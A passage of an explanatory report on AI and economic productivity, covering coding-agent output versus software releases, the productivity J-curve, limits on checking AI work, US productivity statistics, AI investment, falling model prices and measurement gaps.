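| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

With AI agents, developers produced 17 times as much code but only 30% more releases. People still had to review changes, combine them and decide when a version was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks across the economy.

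Even software that gets released may not benefit anyone. More new apps are appearing in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but people's total use of newly launched apps has not increased. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need time to discover them. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, where finding customers is not a problem.

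### The productivity J-curve

Firms may also have to reorganise before they benefit. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year, for a total of $10 million. If the firm takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign how it handles orders with AI, output falls to $9 million and measured labour productivity drops by 10%.

The next year, all 100 employees use the new system and produce $11 million. Measured productivity rises 22% from the previous year, but it is only 10% higher than before the redesign. A graph of productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

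The dip appears because national accounts count a new machine as investment, and therefore as output, but mostly don't count a new way of working. If statisticians had valued the redesign at its $1 million cost, productivity would have stayed level in the first year and risen by 10% in the second. Imas reports that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment in software and computers would put the level of TFP 15.9% above the official figure.

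There is some direct evidence of a J-curve for AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 to show that industrial AI lowered productivity and profits at first, with gains coming later. Older businesses had the largest losses. The study covered factory AI, not chatbots, so the size and length of the dip may be different for office work.

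The J-curve can also be used to excuse failure, because during the dip a firm that wastes a year on a useless AI project looks the same as one whose project later raises output. The explanation is more convincing where firms are clearly building something. At Danish workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard think this is consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but they have no data on those firms' later output.

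Part of the investment is finding out where AI is useful. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised around AI. The startups that received this information found 44% more uses for AI than those that didn't. Since even young technology firms had missed so many uses, older firms have probably missed many too.

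### Who checks the work?

AI may produce more work than people can check, which Catalini, Hui and Wu regard as a limit on how much AI can add to the economy. If AI writes 50 reports a day and an employee can check 10, the other 40 have to wait, go out unchecked or be checked by another machine.

The software company with the doubling target came to rely on AI for code review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose to about 84%. When people did review code, they increasingly approved it without comment.

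The company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its changes, which suggests the lighter human review did little immediate harm. But some problems take longer to appear, such as code that nobody on the staff understands well enough to change.

Checking AI output also reduces the time it saves. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, 49% of the technical staff who described what had slowed them down mentioned wrong or low-quality output, and 18% mentioned the work of verifying it. One wrote that prompting and reviewing can eventually take more time than AI saves. The survey's figure for hours saved leaves out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, so some of the time an employee saves may create extra work for others.

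People may get worse at checking work as they rely on AI. Imas describes an experiment in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who used AI finished only about two minutes faster and scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on finding errors.

Science has a similar problem. The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators were seeing more papers with little substance, and on 1 October it limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). A limit per person doesn't help much if more people submit papers, and total submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education.

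### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. Two of them had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They still expect AI to improve quickly and change society a great deal.

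Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want researchers to work out how to test drugs faster, such as with computer simulations, and how to reform the institutions that approve drugs.

One reply is that firms will need to reorganise less to use more capable agents. A chatbot can do only parts of a job, so a firm has to redesign its work around it. An agent that could do the whole job could use the same email account, software and instructions as the employee it replaced, and might also do some of the reorganising. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, treat coordination as a task in its own right and suggest that AI could take over parts of it.

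New firms could also avoid the problem by building their work around AI from the start. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) finds that such startups have flatter hierarchies than others but similar valuations, and interprets this as more value per employee. But valuations depend on what investors expect, so they are weak evidence of what these firms produce today.

The GitHub figures don't show that better agents are already removing bottlenecks, which should let more of the gain in coding reach the finished product. Each 1% increase in commits came with an increase in releases of about 0.3% with autocomplete, and about 0.25% with agents as well. Agents have raised the number of releases, but mainly by producing far more code.

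The company with the doubling target also saw no clear jump in AI users' output after any of three major model releases, although its records don't show which model each developer used. The gains were mostly in newer projects, with almost none in the oldest code. This supports the view that existing systems slow AI down and that new firms can move faster.

The company's switch to automated review is the best evidence for the reply. Human review was a bottleneck, and AI took over much of it within months of the company setting the target, with no visible rise in faulty code. Other firms could do the same where mistakes are easy to find and undo. Hospitals and drug regulators have much less room to experiment, so better agents alone would probably take longer to speed up their work.

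## Do national statistics show compounding productivity?

If AI makes many firms more productive, output per hour (labour productivity) should rise across the whole economy. In US nonfarm businesses, it grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) quarterly release *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. Output rose at that rate while hours worked didn't change.

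A single quarter is a poor guide, because an annualised rate assumes that three months of growth will continue for a year. The quarter before had a rate of only 2.1%. Longer periods look less dramatic:

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

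Productivity growth was close to 3% during the internet boom, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. It has clearly recovered from the slow 2010s, but only to about its post-war average.

Total factor productivity (TFP) figures take longer to appear. Janocha Redmond (2026), in *AI and the rise of software investment*, puts TFP growth from 2019 to 2024 at 1.1%. If that is an annual average, as such figures usually are, TFP accounts for roughly half of the growth in labour productivity, and extra capital and skills account for the rest.

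Revisions can change these numbers considerably. BLS first estimated the latest quarter's productivity growth at 3.6%, then raised it to 4.9% after revising output up. This raised growth over the year from 2.1% to 2.4%. Earlier, in March 2026, BLS left output unchanged but lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters, which raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

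### Is AI already in the numbers?

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the customer-support study, argued in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that his argument rested on new jobs figures. BLS had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. He calculated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with 1.4% a year over the previous decade.

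The jobs revision explains only a small part of that difference. The US has about 160 million payroll jobs, so 403,000 fewer of them raises output per worker by about 0.25%. The official growth figure also depends on which periods are compared. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which reprints a BLS release, gives growth of 2.8% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, but only 2.2% from the 2024 average to the 2025 average.

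*What is the impact of AI on productivity?* originally said that the gains from workplace trials were not yet showing up in national data, but in March Alex Imas changed that view after seeing signs of them in the revised figures. Jason Furman, a former White House economic adviser who had been sceptical, also changed his mind. He found that productivity was 2.2% above the level that the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, a difference of less than 0.4 percentage points a year over six years.

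All three rely on a similar inference. Productivity has risen faster than expected, and trials show that AI can raise it, so AI is probably part of the cause. The national figures alone can't confirm this, because they would look the same if something else had caused the rise.

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, doubt the inference mainly because of the timing. Carollo and colleagues (November 2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023. ChatGPT had been released only weeks earlier, so very few firms could have reorganised their work around it by then.

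Other causes fit that date better. BMO, a Canadian bank, points to strong business investment and to workers who left restaurants and shops for more productive industries after the pandemic. If someone moves from a job that produces $30 an hour to one that produces $60, national productivity rises even if neither employer has become more productive.

The pattern across industries doesn't clearly point to AI either. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but that this explains little of the national pickup, most of which comes from a small group of industries. Soto and colleagues find that the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, have higher productivity growth than the rest, but that the gap has stayed fairly steady over time. If AI were causing the gap, it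 should have widened as AI spread.

The information sector, which includes software and publishing, may be an exception. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

Direct estimates of AI's contribution vary widely. The St. Louis Fed estimated in 2025 that generative AI might have raised labour productivity by up to 1.1% to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, or roughly 0.4 points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, put the contribution to TFP growth in 2025 at 0.01 points. The first estimate relies on workers' reports of time saved, which the METR trial suggests can be badly wrong. Even if it is accurate, 0.4 points would explain only half of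 the 0.8-point rise in productivity growth since the 2010s.

The timing argument is strong for 2023 and 2024 but weaker for 2026. Workers moving to better jobs after the pandemic would have raised productivity only while they kept moving. If productivity growth stays well above 2% after those moves end, something else must be sustaining it, and AI is a more plausible candidate now than it was three years ago. Brynjolfsson also said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

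Europe may benefit less than the United States. Jonathan Haskel and colleagues project a long-run gain from AI of up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to a summary by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. They extend recent trends in software and related investment. Imas describes a survey of more than 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by an estimated 4%. If adopters produced 40% of Europe's output, that would be a one-time gain of 1.6% in the total.

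### Building data centres and using them

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not customers use it. GDP rises by less than the amount spent, since much of the equipment is imported. If a US company spends $10 billion on servers and $7 billion of that goes on imports, investment rises by $10 billion but net exports fall by $7 billion, so GDP rises by only $3 billion.

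Soto and colleagues make this adjustment for software, data centres, power facilities and computers. They find that these categories contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the net effect varied a lot between quarters because imports sometimes rose sharply too. AI investment was about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026. If it doubled within a year and 70% of the increase went on imports, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point to GDP growth.

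Construction also takes labour. If electricians wire a data centre instead of an office block and produce the same value per hour, productivity doesn't rise. GDP may still rise if more electricians are working.

Like any extra capital, the data centre raises labour productivity but not TFP once it opens. If AI equipment earns 2% of national income and the amount of it per hour worked grows by 30% in a year, this adds 0.6 percentage points to labour productivity growth. TFP rises when customers get more out of the equipment than its cost would suggest, or when AI companies get better at producing it. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians may credit some of the gain to the wrong component of labour productivity growth.

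A rise in labour productivity during an investment boom is weak evidence that using AI is making the economy more efficient, because the rise could come entirely from extra capital. That source of growth would fade if the investment stopped.

### A one-off gain can look like acceleration

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, distinguish three kinds of invention. Some raise productivity growth only while they spread, as electric light did until every factory had it. The other two kinds have longer-lasting effects. General-purpose technologies, such as the electric motor, keep improving and lead to further inventions, and inventions such as the microscope improve research itself.

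Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI has features of both kinds of technology with lasting effects. But they add that total growth will rise only if AI contributes more than enough to offset the shrinking contribution of earlier information technology. For example, if older software used to add half a percentage point a year to growth and now adds a quarter, AI has to add a quarter of a point to keep growth where it was.

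A one-off gain can look like an acceleration because new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In this invented example, AI gives each firm that adopts it a one-time 10% productivity gain, and growth would otherwise be 2%.

| Year | Share of firms that have adopted | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 60% | 5.5% |
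| 5 | 85% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 95% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 95% | 2.0% |

Growth speeds up for four years as if the gains were compounding, and the difference appears only after most firms have adopted AI. If better AI also made existing users 3% more productive every year, growth in year 7 would be nearly 5% instead of 2%. That 3% would have to rise for growth to keep accelerating.

Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, so faster productivity growth over the next few years could come from wider adoption or from compounding. Random variation makes the two even harder to tell apart. If productivity growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point in a given year, it takes about four years of data to detect a one-point rise.

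### Testing for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for other signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines a singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing spread through the whole economy. This requires computing to substitute well for other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1. People then spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, so the fastest-improving part of the economy also becomes the largest.

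As an economy approaches a singularity, productivity growth should keep rising, capital should take a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Nordhaus tested for signs like these, found that most of the tests failed, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

Productivity growth has not kept rising. It was 2.8% over the four quarters of 2025 and 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though AI models improved a great deal in between.

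Capital's share of income has risen, but this doesn't show that AI capital earned the increase. Workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7% in a year, but strong demand or weak competition can raise profits without any automation.

The third sign is close to one of two measures that Bontadini and colleagues propose for tracking AI's spread: the share of income that goes to AI capital, and the price of using it after adjusting for quality. The two belong together because σ links them:

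AI capital's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (wage ÷ price of AI capital)^(σ−1)

Suppose the price of AI capital halves relative to wages. If σ is 1.5, AI capital's income rises by 41% relative to labour's. If σ is 0.5, it falls by 29%, because firms buy more AI but not enough to offset the lower price. So if AI capital's price fell while its share of income rose across the economy, that would be a sign that AI is replacing other inputs on a large scale.

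### The price is falling fast

Bontadini and colleagues collected the launch prices of 21 leading models from March 2023 to March 2026 and fitted trends to 19 of them. The price per token fell by 24.5% a year. To adjust for quality, they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The quality-adjusted price fell by 38.5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 56%.

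Dividing by the score is a crude adjustment because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. It treats a model that scores 150 as 25% better than one that scores 120. If Epoch AI had added 100 points to every score, the measured price would fall more slowly, even though the models would be just as capable.

The index also tracks the price of the best models instead of the cheapest way to do a given job. GPT-4 cost $45 per million tokens at its launch in March 2023. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek launched R1, a more capable model, at $1.37, or 97% less. Bontadini and colleagues left R1 out of the trend because they regard its price as a new competitor's strategy to enter the market. But customers who needed only GPT-4's abilities still saved money, so 38.5% a year probably understates how quickly prices fell for them.

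### The gains are concentrated in software

Digital capital's share of income has risen sharply in the United States since 2017. Most of the rise came from industries that produce software, with only a modest increase elsewhere.

The acceleration in TFP growth was similarly concentrated. Bontadini and colleagues report that software-producing industries contributed more than 40% of it, though they make up only about 6% of the nonfarm economy. If annual national TFP growth had risen by half a percentage point, for example, software producers would have contributed more than 0.2 points, and their own TFP growth would have had to rise by more than three points.

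Counting the use of software as well as its production makes the effect larger. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, attribute half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research. They also attribute to it half of the acceleration since 2012–2017, which allows a simple breakdown:

| | 2012–2017 | 2017–2024 |
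|---|---|---|
| Contribution of software | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| Everything else | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| Labour productivity growth a year | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Software can't fully explain the acceleration that began in 2017, because the contribution from everything else rose just as much. "Software" here also includes ordinary programs and older kinds of machine learning, so it could have contributed a lot to the acceleration even if chatbots contributed almost nothing. This helps explain how Bontadini and colleagues can find that AI already affects official productivity figures while Carollo and colleagues find little effect.

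One would expect this concentration if software were speeding up its own production before it transformed other industries. Bontadini and colleagues describe such a loop, which also lowers the price other industries pay for AI.

Their estimates for other industries don't suggest a singularity. Using data from 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, they find an elasticity of substitution of 0.39 between software and all other inputs. When they simulate a 10% annual fall in the price of computers, communications equipment and software, the share of income going to this capital shrinks to nothing within 30 years, and labour's share rises. Farming similarly became so productive that it is now a tiny part of rich economies.

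These estimates use data from before generative AI and leave out the information industry, where digital capital's share has risen most. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which might raise the elasticity above 1.

### What the statistics miss

These figures may not show some of AI's spread because of how statisticians treat cloud services. An insurer that buys its own AI system adds to its recorded capital. If it instead pays a cloud provider $3 million a year for the same service, statisticians count the payment as a running expense, like stationery. The insurer's value added, which is its sales minus such expenses, is $3 million lower, so its measured productivity is lower too.

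This error mostly cancels out across the whole economy because the $3 million is counted as the provider's income. But it makes AI's returns look more concentrated among AI companies than its use is. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back to the industries that made them, the gap between software producers and everyone else narrows considerably, although their adjustment includes cloud services unrelated to AI.

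The effect on TFP outside the software industry is less clear, since two errors have opposite effects. Understating value added lowers measured TFP, but leaving out the rented capital raises it, because the firm seems to produce its output with fewer inputs. Bontadini and colleagues expect the first error to be larger while spending on cloud AI is growing quickly, so measured TFP would be too low.

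Measured output is also too low when statisticians miss quality improvements. If a software company raises its price by 10% for a version with much better AI features, and statisticians record only the higher price, they count an improvement as inflation. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen recently, possibly for this reason. Missed price cuts have the same effect in services, where statisticians often estimate output from revenue. If AI lets a law firm draft the same number of contracts at half the price, and the price index doesn't reflect the cut, the firm's measured output halves.

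For AI services, this error is still small. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI software and services at $72 billion in 2025. If official statistics recorded the 24.5% fall in token prices but missed the further improvement in quality, they would understate output by about $16 billion in a year. Even if all of that output were American, it would be roughly 0.05% of US GDP. Businesses also buy much of this output to make their own products, so part of the error only shifts measured productivity growth from AI companies to their customers. The error could become important if revenue reaches the $1.9 trillion that Bontadini and colleagues project for 2035.

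GDP measures production for sale, so it leaves out most of the benefit people get from free chatbots. If someone uses one instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP is $200 lower even though that person is better off. At work, though, free chatbots can make TFP look higher than it should. When an employee uses one to finish a report sooner, any extra output counts, but the chatbot doesn't appear among the firm's inputs.

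The time firms spend reorganising, which produces the J-curve, may be the largest item the statistics miss. If workers across the economy went from spending no time redesigning their work around AI to spending 2% of their time on it within two years, measured productivity growth would be about one percentage point a year too low. It would be too high by a similar amount when they returned to their normal work, so a later surge could partly reflect this earlier, unmeasured effort.
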